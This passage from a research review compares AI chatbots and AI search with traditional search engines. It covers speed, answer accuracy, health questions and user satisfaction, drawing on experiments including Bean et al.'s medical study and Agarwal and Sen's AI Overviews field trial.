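| Khodakov | Grok 4.3 with retrieval | Identify apple diseases | 33% shorter | 3 correct against 0 |
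| Rahman and colleagues (self-selected groups) | ChatGPT and similar tools | English test | 23% shorter | 8 points more accurate |
| Wazzan and colleagues | Bing Chat | Locate a street scene | Same limit for all | 15% fewer points |
| Gong and colleagues | Agent without retrieval | Research a topic in pairs | 20% longer | 0.35 lower for detail (out of 7) |
| Gong and colleagues | Agent with retrieval | Research a topic in pairs | 28% longer | 0.32 lower for detail (out of 7) |
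| Allu and Kagan | GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with retrieval | Choose a live event | 26% longer | Less valued choices |

### Why does AI search save time?

Khodakov's browser records show most clearly where the time goes.

| Average per person | Thesis, DuckDuckGo | Thesis, Grok | Apples, DuckDuckGo | Apples, Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 566 | 442 | 505 | 337 |
| Queries | 7.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
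| Pages opened | 23.3 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 3.5 |
| Different websites | 8.5 | 1.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |

The total time, *T*, is the number of queries, *q*, multiplied by the average time per query, *t*, which covers typing, waiting, reading and opening pages. The two tools therefore compare as follows:

$$\frac{T_{\text{AI}}}{T_{\text{search}}} = \frac{q_{\text{AI}}}{q_{\text{search}}} \times \frac{t_{\text{AI}}}{t_{\text{search}}}$$

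A single query took about a third longer with Grok than with DuckDuckGo, but people needed only about half as many. The ratio of total time with Grok to total time with DuckDuckGo was therefore 0.58 × 1.36 = 0.78 on the thesis task and 0.50 × 1.34 = 0.67 on the apples task.

The most visible saving is that AI search users open fewer pages. Grok users opened about one page per query, while DuckDuckGo users opened two or three. In the experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, 12% of ChatGPT users opened any outside website, against 73% of Google users. But on the thesis task, Grok users opened 19 fewer pages and saved only 124 seconds, or about six seconds a page. Browser histories overcount pages because a single visit can leave several entries. Even so, writing questions, waiting for replies and reading them probably took up much of the time that Grok users saved by opening fewer pages.

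Users also save time by writing longer queries in AI search. Wazzan and colleagues counted 6.06 words per query with Bing Chat and 4.19 with Bing, and 73% of the Bing Chat queries were questions, compared with 17% of the Bing queries. A longer query takes more typing, but it gives the tool more information about what the user wants, so the user has less need to try again. The Bing Chat group made 1.04 queries per round and the Bing group made 1.98, which works out to about 6.3 words typed per round with Bing Chat and 8.3 with Bing.

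ChatGPT users probably save the most time by having the model combine the information. Comparing three theme parks on four criteria, for example, takes twelve facts, which may be spread over a dozen pages. A Google user has to find and remember each fact before comparing them, while a ChatGPT user can ask for the whole comparison at once. This fits another result from Kaiser and colleagues, summarised by Khodakov, that Google users did better when they visited more sources, while the number of sources made no significant difference for ChatGPT users.

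Khodakov describes how one DuckDuckGo user did this work by hand. The user searched for the thesis prize, found a researcher's name, and then searched for the name, the name with the university, and finally the title of a thesis on quantum networks. After visiting eight websites, the user ended up with that thesis, but the right one was about mental health chatbots. Each step depended on the one before, so an early mistake wasted all the later steps.

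But the low scores in the same experiment suggest that Grok users finished sooner because they had an answer sooner, whether or not it was right. Hardly anyone found the right answers, so finding them faster can't explain the speed. A chatbot usually supplies a plausible answer to the first question, whereas people using a list of links have nothing to enter until they find an answer themselves. AI search therefore saves some time by letting users stop before they notice that they haven't solved the problem.

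The same arithmetic explains why the pairs in the experiment by Gong and colleagues took longer with the agent without retrieval. They made 25.6 requests per task to the agent and 11.5 to the plugin with the list of results. That is 2.23 times as many requests, with about half as much time per request (0.49 times), so the session was 10% longer. The pairs asked the agent more because asking was so easy. Its answers were also short, and 26 students said that its content was insufficient, so a single reply often led to another question.

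The agent with retrieval had to rewrite the question, run a search, fetch each page, extract the relevant passages and write an answer from them before it could reply. Sometimes it first asked the user what they meant. In the experiment by Allu and Kagan, some of the extra time came from composing requests, because describing a good night out in a sentence or two takes longer than clicking "Music" in a menu.

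AI search also saves little when the user needs the source itself, as a researcher looking for a dataset does. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) added an AI summary of the top five results to a search engine for social science publications and datasets. Thirty people used it with and without the summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries, and when summaries were available they clicked on only slightly fewer results and reworded their queries only slightly less often.

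### Which tasks go with better or worse answers?

AI search does best when the question has a definite answer, the facts are public but scattered, and the user can put everything that matters into words, as with the theme parks. It also does well when the answer is a piece of writing, as in the English tests, although there the model does much of the task itself. For example, it can paraphrase a sentence for a student, while a traditional search engine can only help the student find the rules for paraphrasing.

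Tasks that start from a picture are harder to put into words. The street-scene experiment didn't allow players to search with the image, so they had to notice a clue, such as an unfamiliar word on a road sign, and describe it to Bing Chat. Several reported trouble phrasing their questions. With the Bing search engine, they could type the word from the sign and look through the results for a place name. Current chatbots accept photographs, so users no longer have to describe them, but the pictures can still be hard to interpret. Khodakov's participants could give Grok the photographs of the apples, and most of the diagnoses were still wrong.

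Open-ended choices are also difficult with a chatbot, because users may not know what they can ask for. In the experiment by Allu and Kagan, people who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did as well with the chatbot as with filters, but people who were browsing did worse with the chatbot. Without a menu, they asked for kinds of event that the catalogue did not contain, or kept to the few kinds they thought of. They also tended to take one of the first suggestions, apparently because writing the request had used up their patience. Both habits were associated with less valued choices, but the researchers did not assign people to these habits, so people with weaker preferences may have searched less carefully.

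A better model doesn't necessarily help with this. Allu and Kagan ran the chatbot on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and found no significant difference between them on any outcome. All three drew on the same retrieved events, so a more capable model could describe the options better but could not show users what else to ask for. In the fact-checking task in Xu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the problem was the chatbot's own factual errors, which a better model could correct.

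Specialised material raises the risk of small errors that a casual reader would miss. Before their user study, Schott and colleagues checked summaries for ten social science queries against the catalogue entries given to the model. They judged five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries fully correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they judged two fully correct and eight partly correct, with errors that included wrong or invented study numbers. Both are small or older models, but the task was easy because the prompt contained all the information they needed. A wrong study number matters little to someone who wants the gist of a topic, but it misdirects a researcher looking for the dataset.

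## Do people answer health questions better with a chatbot or a search engine?

A person using a chatbot can get a medical question wrong even when the chatbot would answer it correctly on its own. Most of the experiments described so far scored only the person's answer, so they cannot separate the model's mistakes from those that arise in the conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the models alone and then tested people using them. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but they ran the experiment between August and October 2024, so the models are now old.

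### Ten medical scenarios

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so that participants had to work out what was important.

For each scenario they received, the 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, chose a healthcare service from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. The three doctors had agreed on the right service. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

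Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which used retrieval. They told the control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of that group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's, and some relied on their own knowledge. AI Overviews were still in limited use, so the control group represented traditional search better than a similar group would today.

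To measure the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one when talking to a user | Chose the right service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models did much worse. No chatbot group named a relevant condition in more than 34.5% of answers or the right service in more than 44.2%.

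The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The interval is too narrow because most participants judged two scenarios and the analysis treated their answers as independent. But even if each person's second answer added no information, the interval would widen only to about 1.3 to 2.3, and the control group would still have a clear advantage.

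The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose a service. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reported that chatbots were "no better than Google". That is accurate for choosing a service, but chatbot users did worse at naming conditions.

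The gap between model and user accuracy also depends on the question. It was about 60 percentage points for conditions but only about 12 for services, because the models chose the right service just 56.3% of the time on average. Even if every user had described the case perfectly and followed the advice, more than four in ten would have chosen the wrong service.

### Where did the right answers go?

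The models' answers could go missing at two points. The chatbot might never mention a relevant condition, or it might mention one that the user then left out of the final answer. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the chatbot named a relevant condition, and *u* the share of final answers that included one. Then

$$u = m\,a + (1-m)\,b, \quad\text{so}\quad a \le \frac{u}{m} = \frac{0.345}{0.686} \approx 0.50$$

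Here *a* is the share of users who gave a relevant condition after the chatbot had named one, *b* is the share who gave one without that help, and *m* is the average for the three models. At most half of the users who received a correct suggestion therefore included a relevant condition in their answer. Of the 60 points lost between model and user, about 26 were lost before the chatbot made a correct suggestion and about 34 afterwards.

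The scoring explains some of this. An answer needed only one match to count as correct, so a long list had a better chance than a short one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, even though the question asked for all the relevant ones. They also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

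Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong earlier in the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked, and nine never did. For example, a user with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. The Star reported that user error was behind about half of the mistakes, but 30 transcripts are too few for a precise figure. The share of all conversations that began with an incomplete message could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, and not every incomplete message leads to a wrong answer.

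The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK.

In the most extreme case, two people described the severe headache to GPT-4o in similar words. It told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. Bean told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", but only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of bleeding around the brain. The first had still reported a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, so a doctor would probably have asked how the headache started.

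An earlier trial avoided the problem of incomplete descriptions. In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025) asked 600 people in Germany how urgently a patient needed care, then showed them a tool's advice and asked again. Participants did not use the tools themselves, because the researchers had already entered the full case descriptions. Real patients had written these descriptions while deciding whether to seek care.

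The share of correct answers barely changed after people saw ChatGPT's advice (54.8% before, 54.2% after). Among people who saw advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%, fairly close to Ada's own accuracy of 70% (19 of 27 cases). The ChatGPT result is harder to interpret, because the advice may have been poor or people may have ignored it. In separate interviews with 24 people, Kopka and colleagues found that some accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew, while others felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Both reactions could explain why so many of the British participants left out correct suggestions.

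The control group may have done better at naming conditions because health websites usually describe a condition and its symptoms, so a reader can compare the description with the case. A chatbot user may see only a few condition names with a sentence about each. Bean and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Can tests without people predict the results?

Developers often test medical models with exam questions, which are much cheaper than a trial with human participants. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

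The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. Their answers also varied much less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did. People were no more likely to do well at naming conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did well. A company that relied on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how much its chatbot helps and might fix the wrong problems.

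### Finding health services in Australia

Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) found in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* that people using Microsoft Copilot scored higher than Copilot had alone, and about as well as people using Google.

Simmich and colleagues recruited adults in Queensland between November 2024 and January 2025 and randomly assigned them to Copilot, which retrieves web pages, or to Google. Five scenarios described people in rural or regional areas who needed a health service or a payment. In one, a man who uses a wheelchair cannot afford the taxis he needs to look for work. Participants had to find out who qualifies for a government mobility allowance and which number he should call, given his limited English. The final sample had 47 Copilot users and 50 Google users.

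| Task | Copilot | Google | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find physiotherapy clinics offering remote appointments (out of 2) | 1.47 | 1.40 | No |
| Find nearby aged care providers (out of 2) | 1.20 | 1.12 | No |
| Name the service for aged care applications | 84% | 58% | Yes |
| List the criteria for the mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 | Yes |
| Give a phone number for the mobility allowance | 64% | 79% | No |
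| Find a nearby mental health centre (fully correct) | 53% | 69% | No |
| Identify a travel subsidy (fully correct) | 86% | 80% | No |
| Give contact details for the subsidy agency | 40% | 50% | No |
| Average of all tasks | 68.2% | 65.9% | Not tested |

The Google group did better on all three tasks that asked for contact details, such as a phone number or address. Across these tasks, 66% of the Google group's answers were fully correct, compared with 52% of the Copilot group's. This pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from grouping the tasks after seeing the results. But it resembles the flight-booking task in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, where Google users were better at finding the exact page. The Copilot group did clearly better at listing eligibility criteria, where the user needs a summary.

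The scoring probably helped Copilot, because Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information and took none away for errors or extra answers. The median Copilot user wrote 158 characters per answer, compared with 65 for the median Google user, perhaps because Copilot's text was easy to copy. Longer answers are more likely to include something correct, especially on the criteria task.

The researchers also removed seven participants who had not responded to any of the scenarios, and do not report which tool they had. If all seven gave up and were scored as zero, Copilot's average would fall to about 59% if they were all Copilot users, or Google's to about 58% if they were all Google users. Either change would be much larger than the 2.3-point gap between the tools, so the overall result is best read as no clear difference.

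Two months before the trial, Simmich and colleagues pasted the scenarios into Copilot three times, and it averaged 58.2%, ten points below the users' 68.2%. The two averages weight the tasks slightly differently, but using the same weights only lowers the users' score to about 67.6%. Three attempts are few, and Microsoft may have improved Copilot before the trial, but users could also have raised the score by rewording their questions, asking again after a poor reply or opening the cited pages.

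These tasks may also have been easier to check than the British ones. Anyone can check a phone number on an agency's website, but a person without medical training cannot as easily confirm that a pain comes from gallstones. Still, on nine-point scales, Copilot users were 0.87 points less willing to adopt it than Google users were to adopt Google, and they rated it about one point harder to learn.

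### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The newer trials measure the model's diagnoses or people's opinions of the tool, not the user's final answer, so they do not resolve this question. They do suggest that chatbots can reduce one of the losses by asking more questions.

Doctors routinely ask patients follow-up questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final one in 66 cases. Based on its own data, OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version, and that many newer models make far fewer common errors on health questions.

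*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of follow-up questions. The researchers, most of them at Google, built five versions of a chatbot and randomly assigned each of 13,917 Fitbit app users with symptoms of their own to one version. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these followed the questions that medical students learn, and the other two chose their own questions.

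The researchers compared the chatbot's five most likely diagnoses with the diagnosis participants said they had received from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one. The list included the reported diagnosis 77.5% of the time with the standard medical questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own, a difference that was not significant. Some participants had received their diagnosis before the conversation, which may have helped them describe their symptoms more clearly. Accuracy could therefore be lower for people who have not yet seen a doctor.

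An interview makes the right condition more likely to appear on the screen. But in the British experiment, more correct answers were lost after that point than before it, and a user given a list of five possibilities still has to choose one. Breda and colleagues did not ask participants what they concluded from the list, and none of their groups used a search engine.

Two other trials of chatbots that guide the conversation relied on ratings. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres et al., 2025), people with their own health questions found a chatbot more helpful and relevant when it asked for context, even though this could delay the answer. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults. Participants who prepared for a medical appointment with a structured assistant felt ready more often than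 those who used a plain chatbot. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive but about equally safe. Feeling ready is useful before an appointment, when a doctor will make the diagnosis, but it is not evidence that people could judge their symptoms correctly by themselves.

Newer tools can still give poor advice about what to do next. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases in 16 variations each. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it sometimes advised getting checked within one or two days instead of going to an emergency department. The test involved no users, so better communication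 would not have prevented these errors.

A registered randomised trial is designed to compare the tools more directly. According to a copy of the register entry on the website Syfrah, participants diagnose common illnesses and decide what care is needed, using either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also plan to compare both groups with DeepSeek alone and with doctors, so the trial would measure both the difference between the tools and the gap between DeepSeek's performance alone and that of people using it.

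### Are scripted symptoms a fair test?

Ethan Goh, a doctor who leads a research group on AI evaluation at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may talk to a chatbot differently about a made-up case than about their own health. Bean and colleagues used scripted cases partly to avoid putting participants at risk, and acknowledge that this left out the stress and urgency of real illness.

Scripted scenarios could make chatbots look worse than they are. If a chatbot asks whether stomach pain gets worse after meals, a real patient can answer, but someone playing a patient can answer only if the script covers it. This matters less with a search engine, which does not ask questions. Someone in the control group could read the NHS page on gallstones and compare it with the script. Real patients also have more reason to keep asking until they understand, and can return to the conversation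 when their symptoms change.

People might also do better with scripts than they would with their own symptoms. The British participants had a clear written account of the symptoms and medical history. Real patients have to notice their symptoms, remember when they started and describe them, perhaps while frightened or in pain.

The results from Breda and colleagues indicate that people leave out information even when they aren't following a script. Their participants described their own symptoms, and the chatbot was still less accurate when they decided for themselves what to mention. There is no comparable evidence on whether people with real symptoms are as likely as those following a script to pass over a correct suggestion. They might take it more seriously because their health is at stake, or reject it because it frightens them.

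## Do people enjoy AI search more than a search engine?

In laboratory experiments, people usually rate AI search as more pleasant or less tiring than traditional search. But in an early 2026 experiment on everyday Google searches, people whose browsers hid AI Overviews for two weeks were as satisfied with Google as people who saw them. People whose searches all went to AI Mode were much less satisfied.

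### Laboratory ratings

In 2023, Xu and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT about one point out of seven more enjoyable than a search engine, and later experiments mostly agree. Students in Gong and colleagues' experiment found both AI agents less work to use than Google, even though their sessions with the agents were longer. Schott and colleagues cite Spatharioti and colleagues as evidence that people also rate the experience more highly when an AI tool helps them finish sooner.

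People can enjoy one tool and still prefer another. *From Queries to Prompts* (Zubair, Alhassan and Bello, 2025) notes that participants in an experiment by Kaiser and colleagues said they preferred Google, although the ChatGPT users had been faster and more often right. It also describes four travel-planning experiments by Luo and colleagues, in which people's preference for generative AI weakened when they had to make a decision. In the Australian trial by Simmich and colleagues, Copilot users were less willing to adopt their tool than Google users were to adopt Google. An enjoyment score describes the session that has just ended, while people stating a preference may also be thinking of their habits, their privacy and everything else they use a search engine for.

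### Does AI search take less mental effort?

Zubair and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the task. Their 24 participants, students and staff from universities in northwest England, each did four tasks, two with Google and two with Microsoft Copilot. Two were fact-finding tasks with a single answer:

- Find the name of Lisbon's oldest bookstore.
- Find the name of the least populated island in the Caribbean.

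The other two were open-ended, which the researchers call browsing tasks:

- Find out as much as possible about training for a first marathon.
- Gather information on how to start growing fruit and vegetables.

The researchers estimated cognitive load with the NASA Task Load Index, which participants filled in after each task, and with an eye tracker that recorded their pupil width and how long they looked at the search window. Cognitive load was higher with Copilot than with Google on the fact-finding tasks and lower on the browsing tasks.

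This makes sense if most of the effort of using Copilot goes into writing the request and reading a long reply, while the effort of using Google goes into opening pages and combining their information. Finding the name of a bookshop requires almost no combining, but planning for a marathon requires advice on distances, shoes, food and rest, which Copilot puts together for the user. Participants also wrote much longer, more conversational prompts for Copilot.

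But the order of the tasks could have produced the same pattern. Every participant did the fact-finding tasks before the browsing tasks, because Zubair and colleagues wanted to keep people from learning on the harder tasks first. Nearly all of them used search engines daily, but only four used generative AI daily, and the researchers chose Copilot partly because many people knew only ChatGPT. So for many people the fact-finding task was a first try at an unfamiliar tool, and some of the fall in load may come from the practice they had by the browsing task. Starting half the participants on the browsing tasks would separate the two explanations.

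Zubair and colleagues discarded all the data from one participant who had pasted in the task descriptions instead of writing prompts. This kept the comparison of prompt lengths fair, but it excluded the least tiring way to use a chatbot. Pupils widen with mental effort but also in front of a darker screen, so a difference in brightness between the two websites could affect the pupil measurements.

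In interviews afterwards, participants said they valued generative AI for abstract, creative and personalised tasks, but worried about its accuracy and about their data. Like the load results, this suggests that people like AI search more when a task requires them to combine information. If so, experiments that use quick look-ups would find a smaller advantage in enjoyment, or none, but the 2023 experiment found a large one with mostly short questions.

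### Effort, wording or novelty?

Saving effort probably explains part of the higher ratings, but people can like AI answers even when they don't save effort. Schott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which participants found AI Overviews useful even though the overviews did not reduce their mental workload.

Summaries can also make searching more pleasant without any AI. In 2003, White and colleagues gave people a short summary of each search result, tailored to their query. Schott and colleagues report that these people made fewer queries, finished sooner and described the experience as more relaxing and restful. Seeing the relevant sentence straight away may account for some of what people now like about AI search.

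The effect of fluent prose is harder to isolate, because AI answers also differ from lists of links in their facts and length. Li and Aral's experiment can't measure this effect, because both groups read identical text. A direct test would give one group a connected answer and another group the same facts as separate extracts, then ask both how pleasant the search was. It would also need to check what people understood, since smooth text can feel informative when it is not.

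The effect of novelty on ratings should fade with use, so a researcher could measure it by asking the same people for ratings over several months, but the laboratory studies last an hour or less. The Copilot ratings from Queensland, collected about two years after ChatGPT appeared, suggest that people don't automatically favour a chatbot, but they come from a different tool and different tasks. The 2026 experiment on Google gives better evidence, because regular users had had more than a year to get used to AI Overviews, which Google launched in May 2024.

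### Two weeks with AI Overviews shown or hidden

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, built an extension for the Chrome browser that changes Google's results page while it loads. They recruited Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and randomly assigned each of the 1,065 who qualified to one of three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual, with AI Overviews whenever Google provided them.
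- 374 people saw the same pages with the Overviews removed. The other results moved up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode for every search.

Participants searched for whatever they wanted. To qualify, they had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Their browsing history also had to show regular activity, which excluded people who used their computer mainly for paid surveys. The researchers also excluded 19 people who turned out to work as raters of Google's search quality. The trade publication PPC Land reports that 3,710 people began the screening.

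Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June 2026. The table gives the revised figures for searches that showed an Overview, or would have if the extension had not hidden it. The figures for other searches come from the April draft.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, Overview triggered | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, Overview triggered | 73% | 54% |
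| Clicks to outside websites per search, no Overview triggered | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches, no Overview triggered | 50% | 47% |

A zero-click search is one after which the user opens no outside website, not counting adverts. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) reports in its revised abstract that an Overview cuts clicks by 39.8% and makes a zero-click search 34.5% more likely. The share of zero-click searches rises from 54% to 73%.

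The lower half of the table is a check on the method. When Google had no Overview to show, both groups saw the same kind of page and behaved almost identically, so the extension itself did not make people click more. It also did not slow page loading, which took about two seconds in both groups.

Nearly all the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Removing one from the top raised clicks by 88%, while removing one from lower down made no measurable difference. But Google decides where each Overview goes, so those with a lower Overview may have been different kinds of searches. People may also have scrolled past a lower Overview without reading it.

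Users who were more comfortable with AI tools at the start used the Overviews more. In the April draft, hiding the Overviews added 0.28 clicks per search for these users and 0.15 for the others. Trust in AI information made no clear difference. The more comfortable users should have missed the Overviews most, but Agarwal and Sen do not analyze their satisfaction separately in the draft.

The Overviews did not clearly change how often people searched. Among people who completed the two weeks, those with Overviews hidden made about five fewer searches than the ordinary group's 98. The standard error of 8.57 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. The researchers describe this as no meaningful difference, but the experiment could have missed a change of ten per cent in either direction.

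### How satisfied were the users?

At the end, participants rated Google Search out of five for overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. About 90% of those who had stayed for the full period answered. All three ratings averaged about 4, whether Overviews were shown or hidden. People in AI Mode gave much lower ratings.

| Question (out of 5) | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | Drop in AI Mode |
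|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | about 4 | no clear difference | 1.14 |
| Quality of information | about 4 | no clear difference | 1.15 |
| Ease of finding information | about 4 | no clear difference | 0.87 |

How small a difference could the survey have found? About 320 people answered in each of the first two groups. If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, which is typical for a five-point scale, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly

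$$\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{1}{320} + \frac{1}{320}} \approx \pm 0.15$$

A benefit of a tenth of a point could therefore go undetected, but one close to the size of the AI Mode penalty would be detected.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) planned to have about 1,500 participants in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* but ended up with fewer. They listed clicks and time as the primary outcomes in their registered plan, and the survey as a secondary one. The smaller sample hardly matters for clicks, because they had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points. It matters somewhat more for the survey, where each person gives only one answer per question, compared with dozens of searches in the click data.

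The AI Mode result needs more caution because many people left that group early. Some uninstalled the extension, which meant giving up a bonus payment. Others installed a second extension that sent them back to a plain page of links. The researchers counted both as dropouts and analysed survey answers only from those who remained. Those who left probably liked AI Mode less than those who stayed, so the average for everyone assigned to it is likely even lower than the survey shows. For example, if a fifth of the group had left and would have rated their satisfaction at 2, an average of 2.9 among the rest would become 2.7 for the whole group.

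The dropouts are also evidence about enjoyment, because participants lost money if they uninstalled the extension early but lost nothing by giving a low score on a questionnaire. Some may have left because they resented losing control of their browser rather than because they disliked AI answers. The group that saw Google with Overviews hidden had no such reason to object, and its members dropped out about as rarely as those in the ordinary group.

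### Why do the laboratory and field ratings differ?

Hiding Overviews most likely made no difference to satisfaction because it changed people's searching so little. In the April draft, people with Overviews hidden opened 7.56 more websites over two weeks, about one extra every other day. By comparison, Khodakov's Grok users opened between 13 and 19 fewer pages than the DuckDuckGo users on a single task. Using a chatbot instead of a list of links makes a ten-minute laboratory task very different. Google users who lose Overviews search almost as they did before, and still have the extracts, the other features of the results page and any chatbot they use elsewhere.

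Over 95% of people in each of the first two groups said that they had noticed no change to their search page or were unsure. The researchers read the comments of those who were unsure, and none had worked out what the extension did. This makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also shows that the Overviews did not stand out much in people's memory, even though Google triggered one on 41% of searches. But a feature can save people time without their noticing when it is gone.

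The survey question makes small benefits harder to see. Laboratory participants rate a tool they have just used, for the tasks they have just done. Agarwal and Sen asked for one broad rating of Google after two weeks. Suppose that an Overview improved satisfaction with a search by *d* points, and that people's overall rating was the average over all their searches. With Overviews on a share *s* of searches, and a weight *w* on the past two weeks as opposed to earlier years with Google, the expected difference between the groups is

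$$\Delta = s\,w\,d$$

In the 2023 laboratory comparison, participants rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT 0.79 points higher than with Google on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 0.53 points on a five-point scale. If *s* is 0.41 and people based their ratings only on the past two weeks (*w* = 1), the expected difference would be 0.22 points, just large enough for the survey to detect. If a third of the rating reflected earlier years, the difference would be 0.14 points, and the survey could miss it. The equal ratings therefore rule out a large improvement in how people feel about Google, but people may still like individual Overviews about as much as the laboratory participants liked ChatGPT.

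The two kinds of study also measured different feelings. The 2023 enjoyment scores were partly about fun, while participants in the field experiment rated satisfaction, quality and ease. A person can find AI answers more fun than links but be equally satisfied with Google because both gave them what they needed.

Everyday searches differ less from laboratory tasks than one might expect. PPC Land reports that 71% of the searches in this experiment were for information, and 12% were for doing something, such as buying a product. Only 18% were for reaching a site the person already knew, such as their bank's, where a summary is no use. Hiding Overviews clearly raised clicks only on the searches for information. Those searches may still have been easier than laboratory tasks, which researchers choose because they take some work. A summary saves little effort for someone looking up a film's running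 time.

Searches for a known site were a bigger nuisance for people in AI Mode, because the extension sent those to the chatbot too. But these searches can't easily explain the whole drop in satisfaction. If AI Mode matched ordinary Google for information searches and was worse only for the other 30%, the average rating for that 30% would have to fall by 1.14 / 0.30 = 3.8 points, but it could fall by at most 3, from 4 to the bottom of the scale. This assumes that people average over their searches, and a few infuriating ones may count for more. Still, many participants probably also disliked AI Mode for some of their information searches.

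Being forced to use AI Mode probably lowered the ratings further. Normally, people open it by choice or through one of Google's links, and can return to the ordinary results if it doesn't suit them. The participants couldn't do so without breaking the rules. They had also used the ordinary page for years, and two weeks may be too short to get used to a replacement. The low ratings are therefore good evidence against replacing Google's results page with a chatbot for everyone, but they reveal little about how much people enjoy AI Mode when they choose it. Allu and Kagan similarly recommend adding AI to existing search tools instead of replacing them, because people in their ticket experiment did worst with the chatbot alone.

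Laboratory participants are also told which tool to use, yet they rate AI search more highly, so compulsion alone can't explain the difference. Researchers assign them a tool for a few suitable tasks, whereas Agarwal and Sen assigned one for every search. The results suggest people enjoy AI search for questions that take some work to answer, dislike having it imposed on every search, and barely notice an occasional summary above the links.

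### What does a search without a click mean?

Agarwal and Sen found large changes in clicks but none in satisfaction. In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary of the experiment from the Indian School of Business, they take the missing clicks to mean that users were content with the answers on Google's page. Most users may well have been content, but the click records do not show this.

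Researchers call it good abandonment when someone leaves a results page satisfied without clicking on anything. A person who searches for the boiling point of ethanol, reads "78 °C" and closes the tab leaves the same record as someone who gives up on a muddled summary and closes the tab. Good abandonment predates AI search, since extracts and instant answers can also settle a question. Even with AI Overviews hidden, more than half of the searches that would have triggered one ended without a click.

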